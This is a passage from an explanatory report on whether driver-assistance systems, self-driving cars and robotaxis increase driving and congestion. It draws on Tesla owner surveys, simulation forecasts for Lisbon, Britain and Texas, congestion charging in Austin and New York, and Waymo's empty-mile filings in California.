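Growth in demand also adds more traffic to the road. If new housing means that 150 more people an hour want to drive at any given travel time, traffic rises by 111 cars instead of 100. But new capacity attracts less extra traffic, because drivers respond less to the time it saves. Widening the road by 30 per cent brings 71 more cars instead of 83.

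Route choice can change more sharply. In the earlier example, 1,500 drivers choose between a long road that always takes 20 minutes and a short one that takes 10 minutes plus one minute of delay for every 100 cars. If they all mind delay 30 per cent less, the short road fills until 1,429 cars use it and the trip takes 24.3 minutes. The 14.3 minutes of delay then feel like 10, so both roads feel like 20-minute trips and drivers feel no better off than before, although the average trip takes four minutes longer.

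This does not happen while only a minority of drivers have the system. If 600 drivers have it, they all take the short road, and enough of the others move to the long road to keep both roads at 20 minutes. The 600 benefit without making anyone else worse off. Trips get slower only when more than 1,000 drivers have the system. As in the bottleneck model, early users benefit most, and later users erase the gain by joining the same traffic.

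In the policy brief *Partially Automated Vehicles Are Increasing Vehicle Miles Traveled*, Hardman, Chakraborty and Kohn (2021) warn that congestion could get worse if drivers mind it less, and suggest a fee for each mile driven. Drivers would pay most for long trips, whether or not the roads were busy. A charge for driving in congestion would more directly replace the deterrent that delay no longer provides. On the single road, a toll worth three minutes of ordinary driving would bring traffic back to 1,000 cars.

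### Extra miles or different drivers?

Early data showed that Teslas with Autopilot covered more miles than similar electric cars. Sperling and Hardman pointed out in *How Partially Automated Vehicles Could Lead to More Driving* (2018) that Autopilot might not be the cause. People who drive a lot may choose cars that have it (self-selection). Driving a lot may also make owners more comfortable with Autopilot, so they use it more.

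Hardman and colleagues tried to deal with self-selection by comparing 724 Tesla owners with and without Autopilot. Since they all owned Teslas, the low cost of running an electric car should not explain a difference between the two groups. The researchers used propensity score matching, which meant estimating how likely each owner was to have Autopilot from characteristics such as age, income, commute length, neighbourhood and attitudes. They then matched each owner with the two in the other group whose estimated likelihood was closest, and compared how far the matched owners drove.

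The estimated effect of having Autopilot was 4,884 more miles a year (4,888 in the policy brief), with a very wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 411 to 9,357 miles. This is the effect if every Tesla owner in the sample went from not having Autopilot to having it. For the owners who did have it, the estimate is 4,680 miles, with an interval from 1,125 fewer miles to 10,485 more, so the data do not rule out no effect for this group. *Estimating the Travel Demand Impacts of Semi Automated Vehicles* (Hardman, Chakraborty and Tal, 2022), a later journal version, gives estimates from 4,059 to 4,971 miles.

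Matching removes only the differences that researchers measure and include. The characteristics matched here did not include the age of the car or how far its owner drove before buying it. Someone with family 300 miles away has more reason to pay for Autopilot, but would drive more even without it.

The interviews provide some evidence against self-selection. Only two of the 36 owners had bought their car for Autopilot, both retirees who hoped it would let them keep driving longer. Most owners had not known how useful they would find it. But this evidence is about why people chose a Tesla, and the matching compares only people who had chosen one.

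The survey answers also make an average increase of 4,680 miles a year hard to believe. If it came entirely from the 36 per cent of users who reported more long-distance travel, they would have driven an average of 13,000 extra miles each. That is about as far as the average American drives in a year, and equivalent to an extra 500-mile trip every two weeks. Some people may have driven more without noticing, but an effect nearer 1,000 miles would fit the answers better.

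Some of the miles may also have come from other cars in the same household. The survey covered the car each person used most. A couple with two cars might take the one with Autopilot on trips they would have made anyway, much as the Sacramento households shifted driving to the car with the chauffeur.

### Modelling purchase and mileage together

Asmussen, Mondal and Bhat (2022), at the University of Texas at Austin, dealt with self-selection differently in *Adoption of Partially Automated Vehicle Technology Features*. They used a 2019 survey of 978 people in the Austin area, who reported roughly how far their main car travelled in a year and which of five features it had: a rear camera, adaptive cruise control, automatic braking, lane keeping and blind spot monitoring.

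The researchers estimated feature ownership and mileage in a single model, linked by four attitudes: a wish to control the car, a wish to control when and where one travels, concern about the safety of automation, and interest in using travel time productively. They inferred each attitude from how far people agreed with statements such as "AVs will eliminate my joy of driving". In the model, each attitude can affect both which features people have and how far they drive. The researchers counted the part of the link between features and mileage that comes from these attitudes as self-selection, and the rest as the effect of the features.

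People inclined to have the features tended to drive less, the opposite of what Sperling and Hardman had suggested. For example, those who most wanted control over when and where they travelled were more likely to have automatic braking, but drove fewer miles. A simple comparison therefore understates the features' effect on mileage. For a car with a rear camera, adaptive cruise control and automatic braking, the estimate was 1,547 extra miles a year without correcting for self-selection and 2,297 with the correction.

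| Features in the car | Extra miles a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Rear camera only | 1,299 | 10.6% |
| Adaptive cruise control only | 1,186 | 9.8% |
| Automatic braking only | 607 | 5.0% |
| Camera and adaptive cruise control | 1,600 | 13.2% |
| Camera, adaptive cruise control and automatic braking | 2,297 | 18.9% |
| Camera, lane keeping and blind spot monitoring | 1,341 | 11.0% |
| All five | No significant change | – |

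The first row gives reason to doubt the others. A rear camera helps with reversing, which seems unlikely to make people drive 1,299 more miles. More likely, cars with cameras are newer, and people drive newer cars further. The mileage equation has no term for the car's age. If the camera's figure mostly reflects age, adaptive cruise control adds only about 300 miles beyond that, and adaptive cruise control and automatic braking together add about 1,000.

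Some respondents may also have misidentified their equipment. In all, 119 people reported adaptive cruise control, automatic braking or both, but no other features, not even a camera, which would be an odd combination in a modern car. They may have been thinking of ordinary cruise control or anti-lock brakes, which many older cars have.

The last row matters most for partial automation, because only the cars in that row have both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Asmussen and colleagues were surprised to find no effect there, and suggested that owners might find the warnings and interventions so annoying that they turn all the features off. Only 82 people had all five features, so the study could also have missed a modest effect.

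The study therefore provides little evidence that partial automation itself increases driving. It does show that researchers can't assume which way self-selection works. Heavy drivers may seek out Autopilot, while cautious people who drive little may seek out safety features. The samples were also very different, since most of the Californians were well-off Tesla owners and half of the Texans were students.

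### Newer systems

Both surveys date from 2019, when drivers used partial automation mainly on motorways. Tesla's current system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can handle a whole trip while the driver watches. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a man having a heart attack who used it for the 13 miles from his driveway to a hospital's emergency entrance. Tesla reported over a million users in early 2026. *Tesla cars with FSD Supervised have officially driven 13 billion kilometres* (The Driven, 2026) gives the total distance driven with the system on as more than 8.2 billion miles, but owners might have made most of those trips anyway.

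In the 2019 survey, Autopilot users stood out for using their system in stop-and-go traffic, but the American motoring organisation AAA (2025) reports that many systems now work at low speed in dense traffic. If other carmakers' systems also make their users more tolerant of congestion, the effect could spread well beyond Tesla owners.

These newer systems may induce more travel than the ones in the surveys because they handle more of the driving. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* (2026) describes a 93-year-old woman who can now run errands and visit her son 400 miles away. The story is company marketing, but it resembles the results of the chauffeur experiments, in which retired people increased their travel most.

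No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether people drive more once they have supervised self-driving, but suitable data exist. MITRE (2025), a US research organisation, compared crash rates with and without driver assistance using several carmakers' mileage records for individual vehicles, collected remotely and at dealer visits. Similar records could show how far the same cars travelled before and after they gained a new system.

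A staggered release, in which identical cars receive the software at different times, would make the test stronger. Suppose the first group's average rises from 1,000 miles a month to 1,100 after the update, while the average for cars without the update rises from 1,000 to 1,040. The software's estimated effect is then 60 miles a month, because the other 40 would probably have come anyway, from better weather or cheaper electricity. The comparison would work only if the company did not release the software first to people whose driving was already growing faster. Researchers would also need mileage for each household's other cars, and the time and place of each trip, to find out how much of the extra driving added to congestion.

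## City and national forecasts and the assumptions behind them

The chauffeur experiments and owner surveys suggest how people might travel at today's speeds, but not how fast traffic would move once everyone had responded. Planners simulate whole cities to forecast that. *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that in 2026 Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly, civil engineers at the University of Texas at Arlington, combined 195 estimates from 26 articles. In those estimates, automated vehicles increased vehicle miles travelled (VMT) by an average of 5.95 per cent. *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* (Lopez, 2026) gives averages of about 5.3 per cent for shared vehicles and 6.9 per cent for others.

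Mattingly thinks a rise of this size would be "completely sufficient to break the road" by jamming key junctions, according to Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026). Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, the rise would add 26 per cent to delay if capacity stayed the same. But a 6 per cent gain in capacity would cancel the added delay, and the simple headway formula gave a 9 per cent gain when only a quarter of cars kept a headway of 1.2 seconds. The rise is also an average, and the figures behind it vary widely. Naz and Mattingly warn that empty trips could as much as double the distance driven in a city.

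### How a travel-demand simulation works

The UK Department for Transport's *National Road Traffic Projections 2022* (2022) come from a model with four steps:

1. Estimate how many trips people make, from population, age, jobs and car ownership.
2. Work out where they go.
3. Divide the trips between cars and other ways of travelling, according to what each costs in money and time.
4. Assign the car trips to routes.

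The fourth step produces new travel times, which the model uses to rerun the second and third steps. It repeats all three until people's choices and the travel times are consistent. The first step, which sets the number of trips, isn't repeated, so in the model congestion can lead people to choose a nearer shop or take a train, but not to stay at home.

Dias, Nair and colleagues adapted a four-step model to automated cars and concluded that planners could do the same with their existing tools. They warned that traffic may slow if automated cars disrupt its flow.

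Other simulations follow individual people through a day. Simoni, Kockelman and colleagues (2018), in *Congestion Pricing in a World of Self-Driving Vehicles*, simulated 45,000 travellers, a 5 per cent sample for the Austin area, on a network of 148,343 road segments. Each traveller has a plan for the day, such as leaving home at 7:30 and driving to work. In every round, the computer runs all the plans together, calculates the queues and scores each plan. Time at home, at work or in a shop raises the score, while travel time, fares and late arrivals lower it. Travellers then try other departure times, routes or means of transport, and replace their worst plans. After 150 rounds, scores were within 5 per cent of the previous round's, so the traffic was close to a user equilibrium.

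The table applies the Austin study's inputs to a 10-mile, 25-minute trip. An hour in an ordinary car costs $18, and an hour in an automated one costs $9. The figures exclude the wait for a robotaxi.

| | Money | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | $3.30 | $7.50 | $10.80 |
| Privately owned automated car | $2.00 | $3.75 | $5.75 |
| Robotaxi, full fare | $7.00 | $3.75 | $10.75 |
| Robotaxi, half fare | $3.50 | $3.75 | $7.25 |

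Owning an automated car saves $5.05 on this trip, and $3.75 of that comes from the lower value of travel time. If that value fell by 20 per cent, as van den Berg and Verhoef assumed, instead of by half, the trip would cost $8.00. Fares matter just as much for robotaxis. At full fare, a robotaxi costs about the same as driving, and only about 1 per cent of trips in the simulation use one. At half fare, with a larger fleet and fewer private cars available, about 31 per cent do.

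### Why an average of forecasts is not a measurement

Researchers choose most of these inputs, so an average of their forecasts partly reflects their assumptions. In *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, Riggs (2026) classified the studies that Naz and Mattingly combined and found that most were simulations, often with cheaper travel and a lower value of travel time built in. Few used data on real passengers, prices or the number of people in each car. He argues that this systematically inflates the forecasts.

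Riggs is right that a model in which car travel becomes much cheaper will nearly always predict more of it. But the assumption has some support, since households with a chauffeur drove 60 per cent more. Riggs would rather use fleet records, which can show how far robotaxis drive empty but not whether a passenger would otherwise have driven, taken the bus or stayed at home.

Combining many studies reduces random error, but not an error that they share. If most of them overestimate how pleasant people will find a self-driving car, the average will reflect that error. The articles also average more than seven estimates each, so many of the estimates probably come from the same model with one or two inputs changed. In the single-road example, more pleasant travel increased traffic by 22 per cent, extra capacity by 8 per cent and the two together by 30 per cent. The average, 20 per cent, matches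 none of the three cases and would change if someone ran a fourth.

It is more useful to compare individual forecasts and find the assumption that separates them.

### Lisbon and the willingness to share rides

An early forecast for Lisbon shows how much the traffic from self-driving cars depends on whether passengers share them. The International Transport Forum's *Urban Mobility System Upgrade* (2015) took the 1.2 million daily trips within the city, kept their origins, destinations and times fixed, and moved every car and bus trip to a fleet of self-driving cars. Passengers shared cars in some versions and rode alone in others. The table shows the mildest and most extreme results.

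| Change from 2015 traffic | Shared rides, metro kept | Solo rides, no metro |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven, whole day | +6% | +89% |
| Distance driven, peak hours | +9% | +103% |
| Cars in use, peak hours | −65% | −23% |

Even with shared rides, a much smaller fleet drives further in total, because it also carries people who used to take the bus and has to drive between passengers. Buses carried a quarter of trips within the city, and private cars only 36 per cent. Closing the metro adds 13 per cent to the distance driven if passengers share rides, and 24 per cent if they don't. The rest of the gap between the two columns, a factor of about one and a half, comes from passengers riding alone.

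These results leave out how people would respond to the traffic. The simulation uses fixed speeds for each hour, so extra cars do not slow each other down. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, 103 per cent more traffic at the same capacity would multiply delay by 17, and many people would change their plans long before delay grew that much. The International Transport Forum considered the 9 per cent rise manageable, but not the 103 per cent rise. It noted that automated cars might improve traffic flow, but did not include this effect.

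The favourable result requires almost everyone to share rides with strangers and accept detours to pick them up. The International Transport Forum assumed that people would do this and did not test the assumption.

If the fleet takes over only half of car travel in Lisbon, total driving rises by 30 to 90 per cent, whether or not the metro keeps running.

### Britain's 85 per cent rise in delay

RAC's *New Government report states that driverless cars could increase congestion by 85%* took the figure in its headline from the Department for Transport's 2022 projections for England and Wales. The figure is the rise in average delay per mile between 2025 and 2060 in the Technology Scenario, one of several possible futures the department explored, none of which it presents as a prediction.

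The headline attributes too much of the rise to automation. Delay still grows by 27 per cent in the Core Scenario, which continues existing trends and funded policies, mainly because people become richer, driving becomes cheaper and the population grows. The Technology Scenario also includes a rapid switch to electric cars, which are cheap to run. The Vehicle-led Decarbonisation Scenario is a better comparison because it has the same electric cars without the assumptions about automation. Cars travel 307 billion miles in that scenario in 2060, compared with 387 billion in the Technology Scenario, so automation adds 26 per cent to car travel.

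The department forecasts more traffic because nearly every assumption it makes about automation increases traffic. It assumes that self-driving cars make up half of all cars by 2047, that more people can travel by car and make more trips, that they mind time in the car less, and that some cars drive empty. It left out any gain in capacity from shorter gaps between cars, and acknowledges this as one of the uncertainties.

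The published figures give a rough idea of how much this omission matters. In the Technology Scenario, traffic grows by 54 per cent and delay by 85 per cent. If delay depends only on the ratio of traffic to capacity and follows the same curve throughout, about 30 per cent more capacity on every road would cut delay to the Core Scenario's level. More would be needed to offset the extra traffic that faster roads attract. Headways of 1.2 seconds would eventually add 50 per cent to capacity, but headways of 2.4 seconds would reduce capacity and increase the forecast delay.

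The department also notes that people who don't have to drive are more willing to sit in traffic, so their discomfort may rise less than the delay does. If they found each minute 30 per cent less unpleasant, 85 per cent more delay would feel like 30 per cent more to them, while people still driving themselves would feel the full 85 per cent.

Steve Gooding, director of the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, told the RAC that people could have quieter roads if they gave up owning cars and called driverless ones on demand. The Lisbon results partly support him: there were fewer cars, but the amount of driving rose even when everyone shared.

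### Why traffic gets faster in Dallas–Fort Worth

A 2026 study reached the opposite conclusion for Dallas-Fort Worth, where Naz and Mattingly work. Khaled Abdelghany, a civil engineer at Southern Methodist University (SMU), and two colleagues used the regional planners' traffic forecasting model. They ran it 25 times for 2045, with 25, 50 or 100 per cent of cars automated, and compared the results with a 2045 forecast without automated cars. SMU's *Autonomous vehicles could potentially cut DFW congestion* reports that delay was 33 per cent lower when every car was automated. Letting the cars communicate with traffic signals reduced delay only slightly more.

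The main runs test how automated cars on major roads affect traffic flow. Abdelghany expects them to drive more smoothly, with less of the stopping and starting that wastes road capacity. SMU describes no runs in which people mind time in the car less or cars drive empty, the two assumptions that account for much of the British forecast's result.

The two Texan results are compatible, because one concerns distance travelled and the other delay. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, a 33 per cent fall in delay requires about 10.5 per cent more capacity. If traffic also grew by Naz and Mattingly's 5.95 per cent, delay per mile would still fall by about 16 per cent. Traffic would have to grow by about 10.5 per cent to cancel the improvement. The increase in the chauffeur experiment was far larger, although those households were responding to today's speeds.

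Abdelghany and his colleagues examined what might happen if households and jobs moved from the central parts of the region to its edge or to other cities. With full automation, total hours of driving fell by at least 19 per cent. But the usual worry about self-driving cars is that homes will spread out while jobs stay in the centre, which makes commutes longer. Moving both can keep commutes short, and when people leave for another city, their driving no longer counts towards the region's total.

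Self-driving cars may affect congestion differently within the same region. *The Applications of GIS based Megaregion Transportation Planning Model* (2024) simulated the Texas Triangle, the part of the state that includes Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. In the simulation, automated cars increased congestion in urban areas, where heavy demand and complicated traffic limited the benefit of extra capacity. Congestion fell outside urban areas, where traffic was lighter and there was less new travel.

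### Austin without road charges

Simoni and colleagues' study of Austin assumes both a gain in road capacity, which the British forecast leaves out, and a large fall in the value of travel time. In the model, an automated car needs two-thirds of the road space of an ordinary one, so a road with only automated cars carries 50 per cent more traffic. In one scenario, most people who have access to a car switch to a private automated one. In the other, robotaxis are common and cheap, and fewer people own a car.

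| Change from no automation | Mostly private automated cars | Many robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles travelled | +16% | +22% |
| Total delay | +61% | +87% |
| Share of miles driven empty | 0.2% | 6.2% |

The rise in driving comes largely from people who used to walk, cycle or take public transport. The share of trips made in these ways falls from about 16 per cent to 5 per cent in the first scenario. The totals probably understate how much people would travel, because people in the simulation can't change their destinations or add or cancel activities. The simulation also counts empty miles only for robotaxis, so it leaves out private cars driving home empty to park.

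Simoni and colleagues attribute the extra delay to additional trips that offset the gain in capacity. That can't fully explain the first scenario, where automated cars make about 90 per cent of vehicle trips and raise capacity by about 43 per cent, while driving rises by only 16 per cent. If traffic were spread over the day and the network as before, the Bureau of Public Roads formula would give about half as much total delay, but the scenario has 61 per cent more.

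The timing of trips is a more likely cause. Travellers in the simulation can change when they leave, and they mind time in the car only half as much. In the bottleneck model, such travellers crowd into the most convenient part of the rush hour, and the queue can grow even though the road carries more cars. If so, a four-step model that leaves out departure times would miss much of the congestion.

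| Forecast | Extra capacity | Value of travel time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | None | No effect, as trips are fixed | Peak driving +9% to +103% |
| UK, Technology Scenario | None | Lower | Delay per mile +85% by 2060 (Core Scenario +27%) |
| Dallas–Fort Worth | From smoother driving | No reduction described | Delay −33% |
| Austin | Up to 50% | Halved | Total delay +61% or +87% |

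Delay falls only in the forecast that adds capacity without making people more willing to spend time in the car. But the Austin figures need some caution, because Simoni and colleagues did little to calibrate their model and say that it doesn't predict the city's future. Their printed coefficients also imply that travel time in an ordinary car is valued at about $1.20 an hour, not the $18 they give. This may be a misprint, but if the simulation used those coefficients, its travellers respond far too strongly to fares and tolls.

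### Austin with road charges

All the forecasts so far let people use congested roads without paying for the delay they cause. Simoni and colleagues also tested four charges:

- a flat toll on the most congested 2 to 4 per cent of road links during rush hours, at 10 or 20 cents a link
- 10 cents a mile between 7 am and 8 pm, on every road
- a toll on each link that changes every 15 minutes with the delay an extra car causes there
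- a charge for time spent travelling, at a rate that changes every half hour with congestion across the network.

They tested the last two only in the automated scenarios, because cars would need to receive the changing prices and pass them on to passengers. All four reduced delay. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the change in travellers' welfare, in dollars per person per day, if the government keeps the money. The second figure counts the revenue as a benefit.

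| Charge | No automation | Mostly private automated cars | Many robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat toll on congested links | −0.26 / +0.10 | −3.10 / +0.08 | −1.07 / +0.07 |
| Per mile | −1.00 / +0.21 | −1.70 / −0.24 | −1.39 / +0.18 |
| By delay caused on each link | – | −2.32 / +0.33 | −1.15 / +0.43 |
| By time and overall congestion | – | −1.45 / +0.44 | −0.88 / +0.63 |

Every charge leaves travellers worse off until the government returns the money or spends it on something they value, such as better buses. Even then, the gain from the best charge is only 63 cents per person per day, before subtracting the cost of collecting it. The welfare figures leave out the benefits of cleaner air, less noise and less road damage.

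The charge per mile, which Hardman and colleagues proposed for partially automated cars, performs worst when most people own automated cars. It does not vary with congestion, and people making long trips in Austin have few good alternatives to driving, so many pay the charge without changing how they travel. Charges that vary with congestion work better because people can avoid part of them by leaving at another time or taking another route.

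A toll on the single road used earlier has similar effects. When everyone has an automated car with θ = 0.7 and capacity has not changed, 1,222 cars an hour use the road and the trip takes 22.2 minutes. The best toll equals the delay that one more car causes others, weighted by discomfort. This is equivalent to 6.8 minutes of ordinary driving, or about $1.70 at $15 an hour. The toll reduces traffic to 971 cars an hour and the trip to 19.7 minutes, slightly less than before automation. Measured in minutes of ordinary driving, the travellers' hourly surplus falls from 14,900 to 9,400, but the toll raises 6,600, so the total rises to 16,000.

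On this road, automation therefore adds congestion only if access is free. But a toll is worth less after automation than before. The best toll would increase the total by about 1,080 with automation, compared with 1,250 without it, because a minute of delay does less harm when time in the car is pleasanter. The Austin results also give no clear evidence that automation makes charging more valuable. Simoni and colleagues tested the two simpler charges with and without automated cars, and both produced the largest gains without them.

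### New York's congestion charge

Researchers have measured the effect of road charging in New York, although for ordinary cars. Since 5 January 2025, drivers have had to pay to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street, usually $9 a day for a car at peak times. In *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) used Google Maps data to study the first two months. Average peak speeds in the zone rose 18 per cent, from 8.2 to 9.7 miles an hour. Traffic also sped up in other large cities that winter, so the researchers used five of them to estimate what speeds would have been without the charge. They attribute a 15 per cent rise to the charge. Trips to and within the zone took about 8 per cent less time.

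The charge made most roads outside the zone faster, because people who stopped driving into the zone also stopped using the roads that lead there. Speeds rose by 16 per cent on outside roads where at least 80 per cent of the cars had been heading for the zone, and by 4 per cent where fewer than 20 per cent had. In the Bronx, however, speeds fell by 2.5 per cent. In some of the route-choice models, by contrast, a charge pushes traffic onto other roads.

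The gain in speed also depended on how full a road was. Traffic fell by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but speeds rose by over 5 miles an hour more on the bridge than in the tunnel, because a small drop in traffic made a large difference there.

Two months is too short to show whether faster roads will attract new drivers who are willing to pay the charge. Automation could also make a charge of this size less effective. On the single road, keeping traffic at 1,000 cars an hour requires no toll before automation but a $1.50 toll afterwards. Simoni and colleagues also found that people with private automated cars generally responded less to charges than drivers of ordinary cars. New York plans to raise its charge to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031, which may offset some of this loss of effectiveness.

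New York's congestion charge would also miss much of the driving that automation adds. The city charges a private car once a day, so a car that dropped its owner at work, went home and returned in the evening would incur no charge for the second entry. Ride-hailing passengers pay $1.50 for each trip in the zone, and taxi passengers pay 75 cents. Cook and colleagues cite an analysis by Ostrovsky and Yang, who consider these fees too low because one taxi trip probably causes as much congestion as one private car trip. If the city charged for robotaxis in the same way, there would be no extra charge for circling empty between passengers, however long it lasted.

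## Waymo's records in California

Most forecasts have to assume how far automated cars will drive empty, but in California, companies that carry passengers in automated vehicles must report their mileage to the state's Public Utilities Commission every quarter. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim (2026) used these reports to study Waymo from August 2023, when it began full-time commercial service in San Francisco, to December 2025.

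### How far the cars drive empty

The filings list separately the miles a car drives while repositioning or waiting for a request, on the way to a confirmed pick-up, and with a passenger. Abdelhalim counts the first two as empty. Over the whole period, Waymo's cars made 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles, 46.4 per cent of them empty. The empty share was 64 per cent in the first month and levelled off at 43 to 45 per cent from mid-2025.

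In later filings, which Hubbard analysed in November 2026, the share fell a little further and then jumped. Some of the per-ride figures in the table can be calculated from the published totals.

| | August 2023 | Late 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of miles driven empty | 64% | 43–45% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Empty miles per ride | 5.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
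| Passenger miles per ride | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars drove just over half as many empty miles per ride as at the start. In early 2026, the share of miles driven empty fell because rides got longer, while the number of empty miles per ride stayed the same.

In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 18 per cent further than in the second quarter but gave 3 per cent fewer rides. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for service in new areas, or that a pause in motorway driving, which ended in late July, may have left cars badly distributed. The effect of the pause should fade, but the effect of fleet growth could last as long as Waymo keeps adding cars ahead of demand.

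Most of the empty miles seem to come from waiting and repositioning. Abdelhalim gives no overall split, but Hubbard reports that miles with no ride assigned rose by 50 per cent between the two quarters. Total empty miles rose from about 11.6 million to 16 million. If the distance driven to pick-ups stayed the same, cars with no ride assigned drove about 13 million of the 16 million, or four-fifths. If pick-up driving grew as fast as total mileage, their share would still be about two-thirds.

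Cars also spend less time between passengers than they used to, an average of about 18 minutes by the end of 2025. Abdelhalim found that this gap shrank by an average of 3.15 per cent a month, which implies that it started at around 44 minutes. *Why, Robot* (Smith, 2026) reports a fall from 28 minutes since 2023, but 28.6 minutes is the average for the whole period.

His figure of about 15 per cent monthly growth in trips is also an average for the period, and growth has since slowed. Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, 50 per cent more than a year earlier, an average growth of about 3.4 per cent a month.

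### What the redacted filings cannot show

Waymo and other operators claim confidentiality for much of what they report, so the public versions are heavily redacted. Abdelhalim had only monthly totals for the whole state, which don't separate the empty miles Waymo's cars drove in San Francisco from those in Los Angeles, or those at 5 pm from those at 3 am. An empty car on a quiet street at night delays almost nobody, so the same number of empty miles could cause a lot of congestion or very little.

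The newest filing lists 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, more than three times as many as the previous filing did. But the number of trips in each tract is redacted, and Hubbard points out that the list shows the area Waymo reports on, not where people rode.

The mileage totals also don't show what a car was doing while it waited. At San Francisco's average speed of about 21 miles an hour in 2016, the 2.8 empty miles per ride would take eight minutes. If the 18-minute gap includes the drive to the next passenger, cars may spend more than half of it parked. That would be close to Open Plans' projection for New York, which estimated that cars would be parked for 58 per cent of their waiting time. For the rest of the gap, cars could be driving towards expected demand, going to a depot or circling aimlessly, and the published totals count all three in the same way.

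### Comparison with human ride-hailing

Abdelhalim cites an estimate that more than 40 per cent of the miles driven by services such as Uber and Lyft are empty, so Waymo's record is similar or slightly worse. The transport writer David Zipper told Smith that industry insiders had assured him robotaxis would cut empty driving to very low levels.

The figures for human drivers vary widely. *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (Erhardt, Roy and colleagues, 2019) cites about 50 per cent for New York and 20 per cent for San Francisco. The San Francisco figure comes from cars that were shown as available in the companies' apps. A car disappeared from the app once its driver accepted a ride, so the figure leaves out the drive to the pick-up. On that narrower definition, Waymo's share in California would be roughly 30 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 40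 per cent in the third.

The figures also differ in how they account for the start of the working day. Abdelhalim told Smith that Waymo has to send cars out from depots to spread them across a city, whereas human drivers start from their homes and are already spread out. But 70 per cent of San Francisco's ride-hailing drivers lived outside the city, and their commutes, which Erhardt and colleagues did not track, may have added more traffic.

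Waymo replies, as it did in the dispute over New York, that human ride-hailing is no better and that its own share in California is falling. That share was falling up to the second quarter of 2026, but not in the third.

Central control could in principle do better. In a simulation of New York, *Economic and environmental benefits of automated electric vehicle ride-hailing services* found that managing an automated fleet well, including taking cars off the road when demand was low, reduced traffic by 10 per cent and raised average speed by 4 per cent. By contrast, Waymo's cars gave fewer rides in the third quarter but drove much more. Abdelhalim notes that a larger fleet can reach passengers more easily but also puts more empty cars on the road, which cancels some of the benefit.

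### What Uber and Lyft did to traffic speeds

Empty miles alone do not show how much a service slows traffic. Researchers have measured this effect for ride-hailing with human drivers, and their results are the closest available guide to how robotaxis affect traffic.

Erhardt and colleagues compared weekday traffic in San Francisco in 2010, when there was hardly any ride-hailing, with traffic in 2016. They used measured speeds on 1,450 stretches of road and six weeks of records showing where Uber and Lyft cars were. To estimate how traffic would have changed without ride-hailing, they put the actual growth in population and jobs into the city's travel model, which leaves out ride-hailing.

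| | 2010 | 2016 without ride-hailing (estimate) | 2016 with ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles per weekday (millions) | 4.92 | 5.28 | 5.56 |
| Average speed (mph) | 24.0 | 22.9 | 20.9 |
| Change in total delay since 2010 | – | +22% | +62% |

Ride-hailing increased driving by 5.3 per cent but total delay by a third. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, that much extra traffic spread evenly would add about 29 per cent to total delay, so the additional cars alone could account for most of the increase. Ride-hailing cars also concentrated on streets that were already busy and stopped there to pick up and drop off passengers. Each stop disturbed the kerb lane for an estimated 145 seconds on major arterial roads and 79 seconds on minor ones, including the time traffic took to recover after the car left.

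For every ride-hailing car on a road, the number of other cars fell by only 0.31. Erhardt and colleagues acknowledge that something else, such as delivery vans, might have slowed the same streets. But they found that congestion grew more than expected specifically where and when ride-hailing was common, so another cause would have to follow the same pattern. An earlier study by Li and colleagues found that Uber's arrival reduced congestion in US cities. Erhardt and colleagues object that the study recorded only the year Uber arrived in each metropolitan area, not how many people used Uber or where.

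Austin provided a more direct test, because Uber and Lyft stopped operating there on 9 May 2016 after a local ballot measure failed. *Essays in Environmental and Public Economics* (Tarduno, 2022) used Bluetooth sensors that timed devices along 79 stretches of road. It compared the change in speeds after the companies stopped with the change at the same time of year in 2015, when both were operating.

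Daytime speeds rose by an estimated 2.3 per cent after the companies left. The estimate is uncertain, because a change at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in five even if their departure had made no difference. A second method, which tested for a sudden change in 2016 alone, gave a clearer rise of 4.5 per cent. When Tarduno repeated this test with 134 other dates, only five produced a larger rise.

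The improvement was greatest between 11 am and 2 pm, with little change in the evening rush hour. It faded as other ride-hailing companies moved in, and speeds had probably returned to normal by the seventeenth week. Allowing for those companies, Tarduno puts the upper limit of the effect at 7.6 per cent.

Uber and Lyft had made only about 1.5 per cent of vehicle trips in Austin, so even the lowest of these estimates is large for so few trips. Tarduno estimates that the delay cost other road users $33 million to $52 million a year, about as much as passengers gained from the service. He warns against applying his results to cities with extensive public transport, such as San Francisco. The results also leave out long-run responses. Without ride-hailing, some people would eventually buy cars, which would erode the gain in speed.

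Robotaxis drive empty between passengers, stop at the kerb and work where demand is high, the same features that made ride-hailing slow traffic. Waymo's trips carry an average of about 1.4 passengers, so few strangers seem to share rides. The main difference is that Uber and Lyft arrived in cities with few taxis, whereas Waymo competes with Uber and Lyft and may replace some of their cars. Each robotaxi may also take up more room on a slow street if it keeps the long headways that Lyu and colleagues found at low speeds.

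### What a robotaxi ride replaces

In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove an average of 4.25 miles with a passenger and 3.9 miles without one for each ride. The table shows how much driving this adds, depending on what the passenger would otherwise have done. It assumes the trip would have been equally long and that a human ride-hailing car drives 40 per cent of its miles empty.

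| Without Waymo, the passenger would have | Extra vehicle miles per ride |
|---|---|
| Taken a bus or train, walked, cycled or stayed at home | 8.2 |
| Driven their own car | 3.9 |
| Used Uber or Lyft | 1.1 |

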